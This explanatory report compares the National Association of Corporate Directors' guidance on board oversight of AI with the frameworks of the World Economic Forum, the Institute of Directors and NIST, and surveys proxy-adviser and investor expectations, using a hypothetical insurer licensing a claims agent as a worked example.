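# NACD's AI guidance for corporate boards compared with other board-level frameworks

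## What NACD tells boards to do about AI

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is a US membership organisation for company board members. Since 2023 it has published guidance on how directors should oversee their companies' use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that guidance is in three texts: a primer from September 2023, a report on technology in general from October 2024, and a more practical guide from September 2025.

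### Boards, their duties and NACD

A board of directors appoints a company's chief executive, approves its strategy and largest spending, monitors risk and holds management to account. This work is usually called board oversight, and it doesn't include running the company, which is management's job. According to Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, directors are limited because they serve part-time, meet periodically and rely heavily on information from management. Boards hand much of the detailed work to committees, such as the audit committee, each of which has a charter that states its responsibilities.

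Directors also owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. It includes making a good-faith effort to monitor serious risks, which American lawyers call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware court decision. The Caremark duty is hard to breach, because directors must, roughly, have set up no monitoring system at all or have knowingly ignored information from the one they had.

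Law firms now apply the Caremark doctrine to AI. Fenwick's *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) advises that directors must implement and monitor systems for governing AI, particularly where AI is a "mission-critical" risk to the business. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) opens with a more everyday example: staff at a listed company use an AI tool to draft the chief executive's answers for an earnings call. Nobody checks the answers thoroughly, and one misdescribes the company's compliance with new disclosure rules. On the usual reading of Caremark, the directors would not be liable for a single bad answer, but they might be liable for having no system to catch such answers. The law therefore requires some monitoring but leaves its design to the board, and NACD's advice is mostly about that design.

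NACD (2026) reports a membership of more than 24,000 board members, up from 23,000 in 2023. It is neither a regulator nor a stock exchange, and it does not penalize boards that ignore its advice. Its 2023 primer includes a notice that NACD is not giving legal advice. NACD reserves much of its material for members, and it sells AI courses, certificates and advisory sessions in a company's own boardroom, which are listed on its *Education & Events* page.

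### Why AI needs its own governance

NACD's *AI and Board Governance* (2023), produced with a business group called the Data & Trust Alliance, starts with the role of human judgement. Companies built their controls around technologies that people operate and decisions that people make, but a trained AI system can develop rules and propose choices without human input, so those controls do not always fit. NACD adds that AI advances quickly and produces results at great speed and scale, that nobody can fully explain many of its outputs, and that there was no consistent regulation of its development or use at the time. The last point is now somewhat dated. The European Union's AI Act, for example, was then a proposal and has since become law.

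NACD says boards can draw on what they learned from overseeing cybersecurity, privacy and compliance, and on the strengths of their existing committees, instead of creating entirely new oversight structures. Directors do not need a deep understanding of how AI works, but they do need to treat it as a matter of strategy for the whole organisation, since in NACD's view boards that look only at a technology's risks often lose sight of its value to customers. A company that is slow to adopt useful AI tools may later face them as competitive threats.

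If traditional practices are no longer always fit for purpose, existing committees may not be able to take on AI oversight. NACD nonetheless says boards can largely keep their current structure if they change how they use it. Directors should get more education in AI and much more frequent, forward-looking reports from management. Boards should also revise their committees' duties and consider whether they need members with different backgrounds.

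The primer lists six common risks. Bias arises when historical prejudice in the training data, or developers' assumptions, cause a model to produce discriminatory results. Poor explainability is a risk to the people affected, who cannot challenge a result without knowing why the system produced it, and to the company, which may face litigation. Privacy problems come from the data developers use to train or operate a model. Security and resilience risks include the failure or hacking of AI that supports critical systems, such as transaction processing, and attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads. Misuse covers both the use of public models for malware, phishing or disinformation and false synthetic data that gets back into a model and degrades it.

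The sixth risk is model drift, which NACD's primer loosely describes as models evolving and changing as people use them. Most deployed models do not change with use. Their performance usually drifts because the world changes and no longer matches their training data, as when a new kind of fraud appears after a fraud detector has been trained. The primer's advice to keep monitoring a model once it is in use applies in either case.

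NACD then names six areas for the board to oversee:

- Data quality. Directors should ask whether the company's data are accurate, complete, consistent, unique, of known origin and fit for purpose, and should have management set standards and measure against them.
- Capital allocation. The cost of AI includes retraining staff and complying with new rules, as well as the technology itself. When the company buys a business built on AI, due diligence should cover the target's algorithms and data.
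- A management framework. The board should confirm that one exists, with clear accountability and controls. NACD suggests adapting a familiar one such as the Three Lines Model, which separates the people who run a risk from those who monitor it and from internal audit.
- Ethics. Management should develop or buy only systems that are trustworthy, a term NACD takes from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
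- The workforce. Directors should ask how AI will affect jobs and skills, and how far the human resources department already relies on it to screen candidates or recommend pay.
- Regulatory compliance. The board can make the general counsel responsible for tracking new law.

The primer ends with a seven-point checklist, mostly made up of questions. Directors first find out where the company uses AI, whether it built or bought the tools, and whether management knows which public tools employees use on their own. They then ask how management thinks about the technology, include AI in the board's discussions of strategy and risk, and consider whether any of the six areas calls for changes in how the board works. Two more points cover compliance with current and upcoming laws and the framework the company uses to test its models. The last point covers whether the board needs more expertise or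 education, how to divide the work among committees, and whether the charters need updating.

The checklist has no pass marks, so a board could complete it without learning whether a particular system is safe enough to use. NACD leaves that judgement to management and asks the board to check that someone is making it. This is probably the right level for a board new to the subject, but two companies can follow the advice and end up with very different standards.

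### Spending thresholds and the lone expert

In 2024 NACD widened the subject from AI to technology as a whole. Each year it appoints a Blue Ribbon Commission, a panel of directors, investors and specialists who study one problem facing boards. NACD (2024) released that year's report on 7 October. Its chairs were Nora Denzel, lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, and David Kenny, board chair of the retailer Best Buy. NACD's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* (2024), a two-page summary, groups the ten recommendations under three headings:

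- Oversight: align technology with the company's purpose and values; upgrade board structures; define the board's role in overseeing data; and settle which technology decisions belong to the board and which to management.
- Insight: establish the technology proficiency the board needs; evaluate directors and the board against it; and obtain clear metrics.
- Foresight: treat technology as a core part of long-term strategy; hold exploratory discussions with management; and design calendars and agendas that leave room for the future.

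The full report is for members, but the chairs set out the recommendations at length on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum. Little of the advice is specific to AI. Kenny and Denzel's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom* reproduces a White House list of thirteen technologies for directors to watch, including generative AI. But two of the recommendations directly concern whether and how AI comes to a board's attention.

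The first concerns spending thresholds. Boards commonly reserve decisions above a set sum for themselves and leave the rest to management. This works reasonably well when cost is a fair guide to importance, as with a new factory. But a pilot, meaning a small trial of a new technology, often costs far less than the threshold, so management can start one without the board hearing of it. A company could, for example, test a chatbot on real customers for a trivial sum and expose itself to privacy claims or public embarrassment. Kenny and Denzel therefore advise boards to review what triggers their involvement, and to give strategic, operational, reputational and legal considerations more weight than purely financial ones. Triggers could include a new business model or a change in data use that might affect customers' trust.

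The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is harder to apply than a dollar limit such as $10 million. Deciding whether a project may affect customers' trust takes judgement, and the managers who want to run the pilot are the first to judge. The commission partly addresses this by having boards first ask management which technologies it uses to create value, why it uses them, what the risks are and whether it understands them itself. It also wants boards to permit early experiments and warns that demanding a specific return from a pilot can kill a promising idea. So the board should learn about small projects sooner, without subjecting them to too many approvals.

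The other recommendation is about expertise. The commissioners warn that if a board recruits one director who understands AI and considers the matter settled, the other directors may come to rely too heavily on that person for duties that belong to the whole board, which also puts an unfair burden on the expert. A seat for technology may also set a precedent for seats in other specialisms. One commissioner remarked that "Get someone from Silicon Valley" does not make a board fluent in technology. Kenny and Denzel compare this with accounting, where every director must be able to read a balance sheet even if the board includes a former finance chief.

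The commission still wants boards to look for technology skills when they fill gaps. It also allows for a dedicated technology committee where a company faces major disruption, so long as strategy stays with the full board. But it argues that an expert is useful only if the other directors know enough to question the expert's answers.

### Four pillars and the division of work

By 2025 NACD's focus had shifted from preparing boards to giving them tasks. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) groups the work under four pillars tied to the board's fiduciary responsibilities.

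The first pillar is AI strategy. Directors should agree on why AI matters to the company, put it on the agenda of the annual strategy retreat and hear about it regularly. Quarterly meetings may be too infrequent, so NACD suggests that management report every month, or even every two weeks where necessary. It also warns against "circular governance", in which the executives under scrutiny set the terms of the scrutiny. This is a danger for part-time directors, and more frequent reports from the same executives will not remove it. The outside experts NACD recommends inviting may help more. In one of its examples, a board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, from its own company, a competitor and a company in a neighbouring industry. Seeing that competitors already used such tools gave the board a sense of urgency, and it planned full-day workshops.

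Under the second pillar, capital allocation, boards should treat AI spending with the same rigour as any other investment and include it in the annual budget. They should also protect promising pilots from premature cuts and fund the data systems that larger projects need.

The third pillar, AI risks, recommends including AI in the company's enterprise risk management, the single process by which it identifies, ranks and controls its main risks. It suggests that boards ask management for a map of every AI tool in use and the data each can access. The map would also give a board some of what it needs to apply the commission's broader triggers. Much of the pillar concerns tools that companies buy, since third-party products power most of the common uses. These tools can give different results from identical inputs, and can get worse as real-world data diverge from the training data. This explanation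 of drift is better than the one in the 2023 primer. In ordinary procurement, companies rarely examine what data a vendor trained its model on or settle who owns the output.

The fourth pillar, technology competency, extends the commission's argument about experts. All directors need a basic understanding of AI, and the board must also make sure that the chief executive, the management team and the workforce have the skills the company's plans require.

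Sandlin and colleagues divide the detailed work among three standing committees. The audit committee handles AI within enterprise risk management, data protection, ethics and compliance, and the financial effects of AI investment. It also checks that the company's disclosures are accurate and free of "AI washing", the exaggeration of what its AI can do. The compensation committee considers how AI affects pay, performance targets and the supply of talent. The nominating and governance committee oversees directors' skills and education, verifies any AI credentials they claim, and makes sure every committee's charter includes AI responsibilities. This division gives most of the risk work to the audit committee, which already oversees financial reporting. If that is too much for one committee, Sandlin and colleagues allow for a separate AI or technology committee.

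For each pillar they list "green flags" that should reassure a board, "red flags" that should worry it, and indicators to track. Some examples:

| Pillar | Green flag | Red flag | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Regular reviews of pilots, with explicit decisions to continue or stop | Leaders reluctant to end pilots that underperform | Share of pilots that reach production |
| Capital allocation | Data systems that can grow with the company's AI plans | Departments buying separate analytics tools | Time taken to meet requests for data |
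| AI risks | A full inventory of AI tools, including features inside existing software | "Shadow AI" that staff use without approval | Unsanctioned tools found in audits |
| Technology competency | An approved policy on how employees may use AI | AI presented mainly as a way to cut jobs | Budget for AI training and support |

For the first row, the guide gives its most specific number, 15–25%, as an example of a realistic share of pilots to reach production, meaning regular use in the business. A company running 20 pilots would then expect three to five to reach production. A lower rate is a red flag when nobody understands why the others failed. The guide cites no study for the range, and a company could reach it by piloting only easy projects, so it is more useful for starting a discussion than as a target.

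The guide's eleven indicators, spread across the four pillars, mostly track spending, adoption and the movement of data. Even the four under AI risks count tools and money. None counts the errors an AI system has made, the complaints it has drawn or the people it has harmed, although the text lists bias and unreliable outputs among the risks. A board that relied on the indicators alone would learn rather little about how well the company's AI performs.

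### Who wrote the guidance, and what followed

NACD wrote these texts with the Data & Trust Alliance, its partner in 2023 and again in 2025. The Alliance is a nonprofit that chief executives of large companies formed in 2020 to develop responsible practices for data and AI. Its members in 2023 included American Express, CVS Health, GM, IBM, Johnson & Johnson, Mastercard, Meta, Nike, Pfizer and Walmart. Most of these are deployers, companies that use AI in their business and usually buy it from others. IBM and Meta are also developers, which train models themselves. The Alliance's influence shows in the primer, where five of the 39 footnotes cite a single paper by the Alliance and IBM.

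The 2025 guide has a similar mix of authors. Dylan Sandlin manages NACD's digital and cybersecurity content, Helmuth Ludwig is a professor at Southern Methodist University who sits on the board of Hitachi, and Benjamin van Giffen studies board-level AI governance at the University of Liechtenstein. Staff of the Alliance are also listed as authors.

Most of the 24 commissioners listed in NACD's *2024 Report of the Blue Ribbon Commission* (2024) came from boardrooms and the firms that serve them. They included people from the asset manager Vanguard, the accounting firm KPMG, the law firm Sidley Austin and the World Economic Forum. KPMG and Sidley Austin also helped NACD prepare the accompanying toolkit, as did the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer and the recruiter Russell Reynolds. These contributors know how boards work, and several sell services to boards. This helps explain why the guidance is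 so practical for companies adopting AI and why it assumes that most companies should adopt it, though it does not make the advice wrong, and no passage can be traced to a particular firm's interest.

NACD's later Blue Ribbon Commissions turned to the relationship between boards and chief executives in 2025 and the oversight of strategy execution in 2026. NACD's most substantial new guide of 2026 to deal with AI appears to be the fifth edition of its *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), which it published in April with the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group. The handbook's fifteen tools include a short discussion guide for board decisions on AI. In March NACD was also promoting an AI Oversight Certificate for directors, according to its *Strengthening Board-Level Technology Oversight*. In mid-2026 the 2023 primer was still the featured report on the AI page of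 NACD's *Governance Resources*, so a director who started there would see the oldest of the three texts first.

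## How the World Economic Forum, the Institute of Directors and NIST differ from NACD

NACD wants boards to check that someone has judged whether an AI system is safe enough to use, but it largely leaves the method to management. Three other bodies offer more guidance on this. The World Economic Forum gives boards a way to settle who decides what, the UK's Institute of Directors wants companies to set up formal powers to stop an AI project, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes how managers can find, test and control the risks.

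### The World Economic Forum's 13 modules

The World Economic Forum, a Geneva-based organisation that holds an annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, announced its toolkit for boards there on 17 January 2020. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (2020), more than 100 companies and technology experts spent a year on the work. *Empowering AI Leadership*, the Forum's introduction to the toolkit, credits people from Accenture, BBVA, IBM, Saudi Aramco and Suntory. The partners included the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the law firm Latham & Watkins. IBM also belongs to the Data & Trust Alliance, NACD's partner, so the two sets of guidance share at least one corporate contributor.

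The toolkit is for directors of any company, whether or not it sells technology. Its modules follow the way boards already divide their work, so a member of an audit committee can start with the audit module and leave the rest for later:

- Strategy: brand, competition, customers, cybersecurity, operating model, people and culture, technology, and sustainable development.
- Control: audit, ethics, governance and risk.
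- Support: the general responsibilities of directors.

The launch announcement mentions only 12 modules, probably because the Forum added the sustainable development module later. Each module explains its topic and the board's duties, and provides tools, a suggested agenda and further reading.

The World Economic Forum's *Governance* module is a good example. Directors first consider how the company sets its rules for AI. Can people outside the leadership contribute? Does anyone involved have the expertise to advise? They then look at the resulting structure and ask whether it keeps pace with the technology, supports innovation and specifies how often the company must update it. After that comes a worksheet with four steps:

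1. Directors go through a long list of AI activities, such as choosing vendors and responding to failures. They strike out any that the company does not perform and add any that are missing.
2. They decide whether someone already oversees each activity, and whether to keep or change that arrangement.
3. They consider whether the company needs an AI ethics board, and which of the board's own committees should oversee AI.
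4. They give each person or body a letter for each activity: O for oversight, A for approve, D for decide, R for recommend, C for counsel, E for execute and I for informed.

The letters assign responsibility more precisely than NACD's division of work among committees. For the choice of a vendor, a company might give the chief operating officer a D, the ethics board a C and the risk committee an O. If a row has no D, nobody is responsible for the decision, and if it has two, the people who hold them are likely to disagree. The drawback is that the worksheet takes up ten pages, and a board that debated every row would be doing much of management's job. Directors can delete rows, but the Forum expects most of them to apply to almost any company that uses AI.

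The Forum advises directors to read every module in its toolkit, but it strongly recommends the ethics module to all of them, whereas NACD treats ethics as one of six areas to oversee. The Forum emphasizes ethics partly because boards must make sure that management's AI plans meet the company's ethical standards, which requires those standards to be written down. The governance worksheet therefore begins with setting up an ethics board, training staff, and writing and enforcing a code of ethics, including support for whistleblowers. The Forum also asks whether the ethics board is independent enough to resist commercial interests. This is a fair question, though an ethics board that the company appoints and pays will struggle to be fully independent.

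The toolkit came out almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in it the World Economic Forum wrote that general artificial intelligence was "many years away". Some of it has lasted well. The governance worksheet has rows for AI systems that staff run outside the central IT department, which NACD now calls shadow AI, and for telling customers when they are talking to a chatbot. But it has no row for the false answers that chatbots make up. In August 2026 the Australian Institute of Company Directors, one of the Forum's partners, issued a second edition of its own guide for directors. *Governing AI in the agentic era* (Shaw, 2026) links the new edition to the shift from chatbots to autonomous agents.

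In January 2022, about ten months before ChatGPT's release, the Forum added a toolkit for executives that builds on the one for boards. The World Economic Forum's *C-Suite Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (2022) lists its subjects as business strategy, AI's effect on the organisation, the company's readiness for AI, implementation, and managing risks and ethics. Much of this is a manager's work, so the two toolkits together cover both the directors who ask about AI and the executives who answer. Both toolkits emphasise questions, and the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that asking the right ones can matter as much as, or more than, finding the many possible answers.

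### The Institute of Directors and the power to stop

The Institute of Directors is a British membership body for company directors and NACD's closest counterpart among the three. Its *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, published in June 2025, updates a 2023 paper. A group of members wrote the 2025 version with Erin Young, the Institute's head of innovation and technology policy. One of those members, Pauline Norstrom, first published the underlying framework in 2020 and runs a consultancy called Anekanta, so some of the advice comes from people who also sell advice, as it does at NACD.

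The paper has 12 principles, each with questions for the board:

1. Follow changes in regulation and in national and international politics.
2. Keep auditing which AI systems are in use, what they do and how they fit with other systems.
3. Assess the effects and risks for the business and for the people it deals with.
4. Make the board accountable for AI governance.
5. Set broad goals for AI that match the organisation's values and objectives.
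6. Give real authority to an independent review committee with members from different parts of the organisation.
7. Check, document and secure the sources of data.
8. Train people to use AI well and responsibly.
9. Comply with privacy law.
10. Build security into systems from the start.
11. Test systems, and withdraw them if they turn out to cause harm.
12. Review the systems and the governance itself regularly.

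Most of these overlap with NACD's advice, but the Institute's principles 4, 6 and 11 stand out for how much power they give the board and the review committee. The board should keep a final veto over introducing or continuing to use any AI system, particularly where there are ethical, safety or reputational risks. The review committee, which draws on departments such as HR, legal and IT as well as employee groups, should have formal authority to pause or veto a project. The organisation should test every system before using it, and the board may then approve it, narrow its use, delay it or reject it. The organisation must also have a tested way to pause or retire a system later. The same requirements apply to tools from outside suppliers, whose contracts should include ethical and safety requirements.

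The advantage is that a director can easily check whether such powers exist, because the review committee's terms of reference either allow it to stop a project or do not, whereas a board could work through much of NACD's checklist in a single conversation. However, a large company may use hundreds of AI tools, and no board can study test results for all of them. The Institute says oversight should suit the size of the organisation, and suggests that small firms could share or outsource their ethics review, but it offers no rule for deciding which systems should go to a large company's board. NACD's 2024 advice to replace purely financial thresholds with broader triggers would help with this. The Institute also does not say whether a board could overrule the committee's veto.

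The paper is more specific than NACD's texts about some of the technology. It explains retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model draws on a chosen set of documents as it answers, and suggests that boards ask whether anyone checks the quality of what the model retrieves. It also suggests asking about "tripwires", monitoring tools that look for signs that a system could produce things such as weapon designs. An appendix describes seven uses of AI, with an opportunity, a risk and a first step for each. For customer communications, the first step is to find out where the organisation already uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content).

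The Institute supports the paper with a March 2025 survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders. Nearly two-thirds used AI tools in their own work, and half said their organisation used AI. A quarter were concerned that their organisation lacked an AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. Respondents also named limited expertise, distrust of AI's results and security risks among the main barriers to adoption. The Institute concludes that the findings support its central message, that boards must treat AI as a strategic matter. The findings suggest a demand for guidance, at least among directors who chose to answer, but do not show that organisations following the 12 principles use AI more safely or profitably than others.

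The Institute calls artificial intelligence a contested and vague term and adopts only a broad working definition. In *Responsible AI governance for businesses*, the Institute's press release for the paper, Young says that effective oversight is "not one-size-fits-all" and that the paper is meant to complement decisions about data and AI strategy. Anyone can download the paper, but the Institute reserves some other material for members, such as the webinar on its page *Board leadership in the "age of AI"*.

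### NIST's framework for managers

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, under a law that Congress passed in 2020. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) page, the agency consulted the public through workshops and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and is for organisations in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It therefore applies to developers as well as to the deployers that NACD's guidance is mainly meant for.

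NIST organises the work into four functions:

- Govern: build a culture of managing risk, with policies and clear responsibilities. This applies throughout the organisation and at every stage.
- Map: establish what a particular system is for, where it will operate and whom it may affect, and identify the risks.
- Measure: analyse and test for those risks.
- Manage: decide which risks matter most and act on them.

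The order makes sense because an AI system's risk depends heavily on its setting. A model that drafts advertising slogans may need little testing, but the same model could do real damage if it told customers what their insurance covered. Managers who measure a system before mapping its use may test for the wrong things. NIST divides the functions into smaller outcomes, and the web summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

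The framework also defines the goal of this work, which is trustworthy AI. NIST's definition calls for AI that gives accurate and consistent results, does not endanger people, can withstand attacks and recover from failures, protects privacy, and keeps harmful bias in check. The people who build and run it are open about it and answer for what it does, and others can understand how it works and what its results mean. These traits can conflict. A complex model may predict fraud more accurately than a simple one but be harder to explain to a customer whom it wrongly flags. NIST doesn't prescribe how much accuracy a company should give up for a better explanation. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a page from a software-architecture project, describes the framework as a process for managing risk, with no fixed set of controls.

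In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks, which fall roughly into four groups:

- Harmful content: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; and obscene or degrading content.
- Misleading or unfair results: confabulation, meaning false answers that a model presents with confidence; harmful bias; threats to information integrity, such as disinformation; and problems of "human-AI configuration", such as people relying on a system too much.
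- Data and security: data privacy, information security and intellectual property.
- Wider effects and dependencies: environmental impacts, and the risks of building on components from other companies.

This is a longer list than the six risks in NACD's 2023 primer, and it includes weapons information, which the primer's list lacks.

In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST is revising the framework, and in August 2026 it still described version 2.0 as in progress. The instruction covers only the main framework, but NIST may also revise three of the profile's risks that touch on the same subjects (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts). The four functions could stay the same. NIST is also preparing a version for operators of critical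 infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and released a concept note for it in April 2026. The framework is now listed under *Super intelligence*, the new title of NIST's general AI page, which dates from 2017.

Directors have a rather small part in NIST's framework, mainly under its Govern function. *Board Oversight of AI Risk Through an Ethical Lens*, an article on the website of the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that the framework calls on companies to define roles in AI risk management, including the board's. Managers and technical staff do most of the mapping, measuring and managing. The framework therefore complements NACD's advice more than it competes with it. When directors working through NACD's checklist ask which framework the company uses to test its models, NIST's is an obvious answer, and the Institute of Directors also recommends it to boards.

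Companies need a way to turn technical test results into something a board can use. NIST's bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide that addresses this for technology risks in general, including AI. Under the draft, companies would express these risks in financial, operational and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and decide where to spend money. This fits well with NACD's advice to include AI in enterprise risk management. The draft is open for comment until 7 December 2026.

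### A hypothetical insurer buys an AI agent

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer wants to license an AI agent, a system that can act on its own, to settle claims for water damage. The agent would read each claim, examine the photographs, check the policy, and pay or refuse any claim below $5,000 without asking staff. It would handle 60,000 claims a year. The licence costs $2 million a year, and spending normally needs the board's approval only above $10 million.

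If the board relied on its spending threshold, it might never hear of the purchase. NACD's broader triggers would bring the purchase to the board's attention, because unfair refusals could damage customers' trust. Under NACD's 2025 guide, the audit committee would include the agent in enterprise risk management. Directors would ask management what data the vendor trained the agent on and which customer records it can reach. The compensation committee might consider what happens to the claims staff. But the board would not learn from NACD's suggested indicators how many valid claims the agent had refused.

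The Forum's governance worksheet would require the insurer to name the person who decides how much control people keep. Staff could be in the loop and approve each settlement, over the loop and able to override the agent, or out of the loop. The vendor's proposal takes them out of the loop for small claims, and someone would have to defend that choice. The insurer would also define what level of performance is unacceptable, plan for a failure (for instance by keeping enough staff to take the claims back) and give customers a way to request a review. If it decided to tolerate wrongful refusals in up to 1% of claims, it would be allowing up to 600 a year, and directors might reconsider the limit once they saw that number.

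If the insurer followed the Institute of Directors' advice, the review committee would examine the proposal before the insurer signed a contract. The committee would consider the effects on customers and staff, including whether a customer could understand a refusal and whether an employee could reverse it. The insurer would write safety requirements into the contract and test the agent, and the board would make the final decision. The board might let the agent approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a person, which would keep much of the saving and remove the worst risk. The insurer would also need a procedure for switching the agent off if unfair refusals appeared later.

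NIST's framework would mostly guide the managers who run the project. Under Govern, they would make a named executive responsible. Under Map, they would record who might lose out, such as older customers who struggle to take clear photographs. To measure the risks, they could run the agent on several thousand past claims, compare refusal rates between groups of customers, and try to fool it with altered images or instructions hidden in a document. They would then fix, restrict or reject the agent, and keep monitoring it if they went ahead. The Generative AI Profile would add checks for less obvious problems. For example, the agent might cite an exclusion that is not in the policy (confabulation), or, if it runs on another company's model, behave differently after an update.

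None of the four frameworks would give the insurer an acceptable error rate. This is reasonable for general guidance, since a rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be intolerable in claims. The insurer must therefore set the rate itself. Of the two texts for boards that discuss testing or performance in most detail, the Forum's is more explicit that someone has to set one.

| Framework | Audience | Main unit of advice | Measurable demands | Access |
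|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | Directors, mainly of companies that deploy AI | Questions, committee duties and warning signs | Eleven suggested indicators, with no required values | Some free; the full 2024 report is for members |
| World Economic Forum, board toolkit | Directors of any company | Modules with worksheets | The company defines its own unacceptable performance levels | Free |
| Institute of Directors | Directors, including those of small firms | Twelve principles with questions | No numerical limits, but an inventory, tests before use and powers of veto | Free |
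| NIST | Managers and technical staff of developers and deployers | Four functions with 72 subcategories | The company chooses its own measures and limits | Free |

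## Investor expectations and evidence of what boards do

Many shareholders now want to know who on the board is responsible for AI. Boards can't disregard them as easily as the four frameworks, because shareholders elect the directors, while the organisations that wrote the frameworks don't penalise boards for ignoring them. Shareholder demands are also one of several reasons, apart from NACD's advice, why boards may have changed what they do.

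### How a voting policy puts pressure on directors

Shareholders in a listed company vote on its directors at the annual meeting. A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies, and studying every candidate would be expensive, so many funds buy research from a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote. Two of these firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according to Carlton Fields' *What Part Will the SEC Play in Proxy Adviser Drama?* Each has a benchmark policy that sets out in advance when it will recommend voting against a director.

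Glass Lewis's voting recommendations give directors a personal reason to pay attention to AI oversight. If it recommends a vote against an audit committee chair, some of its clients may follow the advice without discussing it with the company. The result is public, and other boards considering the same person can look it up.

Still, very few directors lose their seats this way. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 candidates failed to win majority support in the US elections that Glass Lewis covered. Only four of them have left their boards, and boards rejected the resignations of another 11. Many US companies elect directors by plurality, so an unopposed candidate can win with a handful of votes. The pressure therefore comes mostly from directors' concern for their reputations and the board's wish to avoid a public dispute with its investors.

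### What proxy advisers and investors expect

Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US policy for 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*, Glass Lewis expects any company that develops or uses AI to disclose clearly the board's role in overseeing it and how the company keeps directors "fully versed" in AI. This overlaps with NACD's advice on committee duties and director education but is much narrower. A company could meet the expectation with two good paragraphs in its proxy statement, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting.

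Glass Lewis generally does not recommend votes against directors just because a company's AI oversight or disclosure is weak. If poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders, it may do so after considering which directors were responsible and how the board responded. The hypothetical home insurer could therefore refuse hundreds of valid claims a year without consequence under this policy until the refusals materially harmed shareholders, for example through an expensive lawsuit. The Caremark duty also matters mainly after something has gone badly wrong. But Glass Lewis needs far less evidence than a court, so its policy is probably the more realistic threat to a careless board.

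ISS relies on a general policy that lets it recommend votes against directors for any serious failure of risk oversight. Its latest policy changes deal with voting rights, pay and certain shareholder proposals, but not AI (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025, *ISS Announces Benchmark Policy Updates for the 2026 Proxy Season*). Weil's *Looking Ahead to the 2026 Proxy Season* reports that in ISS's policy survey, 58% of investors thought it was timely for companies working with AI to use a global framework such as NIST's, while 84% of the other respondents thought it was too early. Investors bear few of the costs of adopting a framework, which may explain some of this gap.

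Glass Lewis's surveys also suggest that investors want more than its policy requires. Wenger reports in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* that 65% of US investors in the 2024 survey wanted all companies to disclose clearly how the board oversees AI governance and ethics, and 49% wanted this responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document. In the 2025 survey, 67% said they assess AI issues case by case, and 29% had no benchmark or voting policy on AI. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, which sells voting advice, and gives no sample sizes. Even so, many investors seem to have a view about AI oversight but no fixed rule for voting on it.

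Some large investors have published their own expectations. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British asset manager Legal & General both ask boards to take responsibility for AI, manage its risks and be open about how the company uses it. Their expectations are closer to NACD's advice than Glass Lewis's policy is, because they cover how a company manages AI as well as what it discloses.

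### Political pressure on proxy advisers

The proxy advisers' power over American boards is now in doubt. On 14 October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that it would stop offering its benchmark voting recommendations from 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End To Benchmark Recommendations* (2025). It will instead issue four voting recommendations, as Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) explains. Instead of facing a single well-known recommendation, a director might then be favored in some of the four but not others, and each investor will decide which to follow. It is not yet clear how the AI policy will fit into this system.

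Two months after that announcement, on 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against what its title calls "Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors". The order assigns most of the work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Trump also told the Secretary of Labor to consider treating proxy advisers as fiduciaries when they advise on shares held by workplace pension plans, according to Securities Law Blog's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026). Fiduciary status would expose them to more legal risk. In the first week of January 2026, JP Morgan's asset management arm said it would stop using proxy advisers immediately.

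States and the Justice Department are also putting pressure on proxy advisors. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Addressing Proxy Advisors and Shareholder Proposals* describes a Texas law, now in litigation, that imposes requirements on the firms, and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general accuses both of abusing their dominance and misleading consumers. The Justice Department has withdrawn a 1987 letter in which it said it would not take action against ISS, and has raised "significant competition concerns", according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*.

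ISS has made smaller changes than Glass Lewis. It used to support several common types of environmental and social shareholder proposal by default, and now judges them case by case. Cooley's *ISS Governance Announces US 2026 Benchmark Policy Updates* (2025) suggests that both investor sentiment and political pressure may explain the change, but adds that ISS had not otherwise signalled any fundamental change to its advisory model. In September 2026, ISS went to court to challenge an SEC subpoena for millions of lines of data on how its clients vote, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026).

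Shareholders may also find it harder to raise AI themselves. Wenger counts nine proposals in the 2025 season that were explicitly about companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024. Most such proposals reach the ballot under SEC Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include those that qualify. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder advocate's talking points, urges Congress to oppose the SEC's rescission of that rule.

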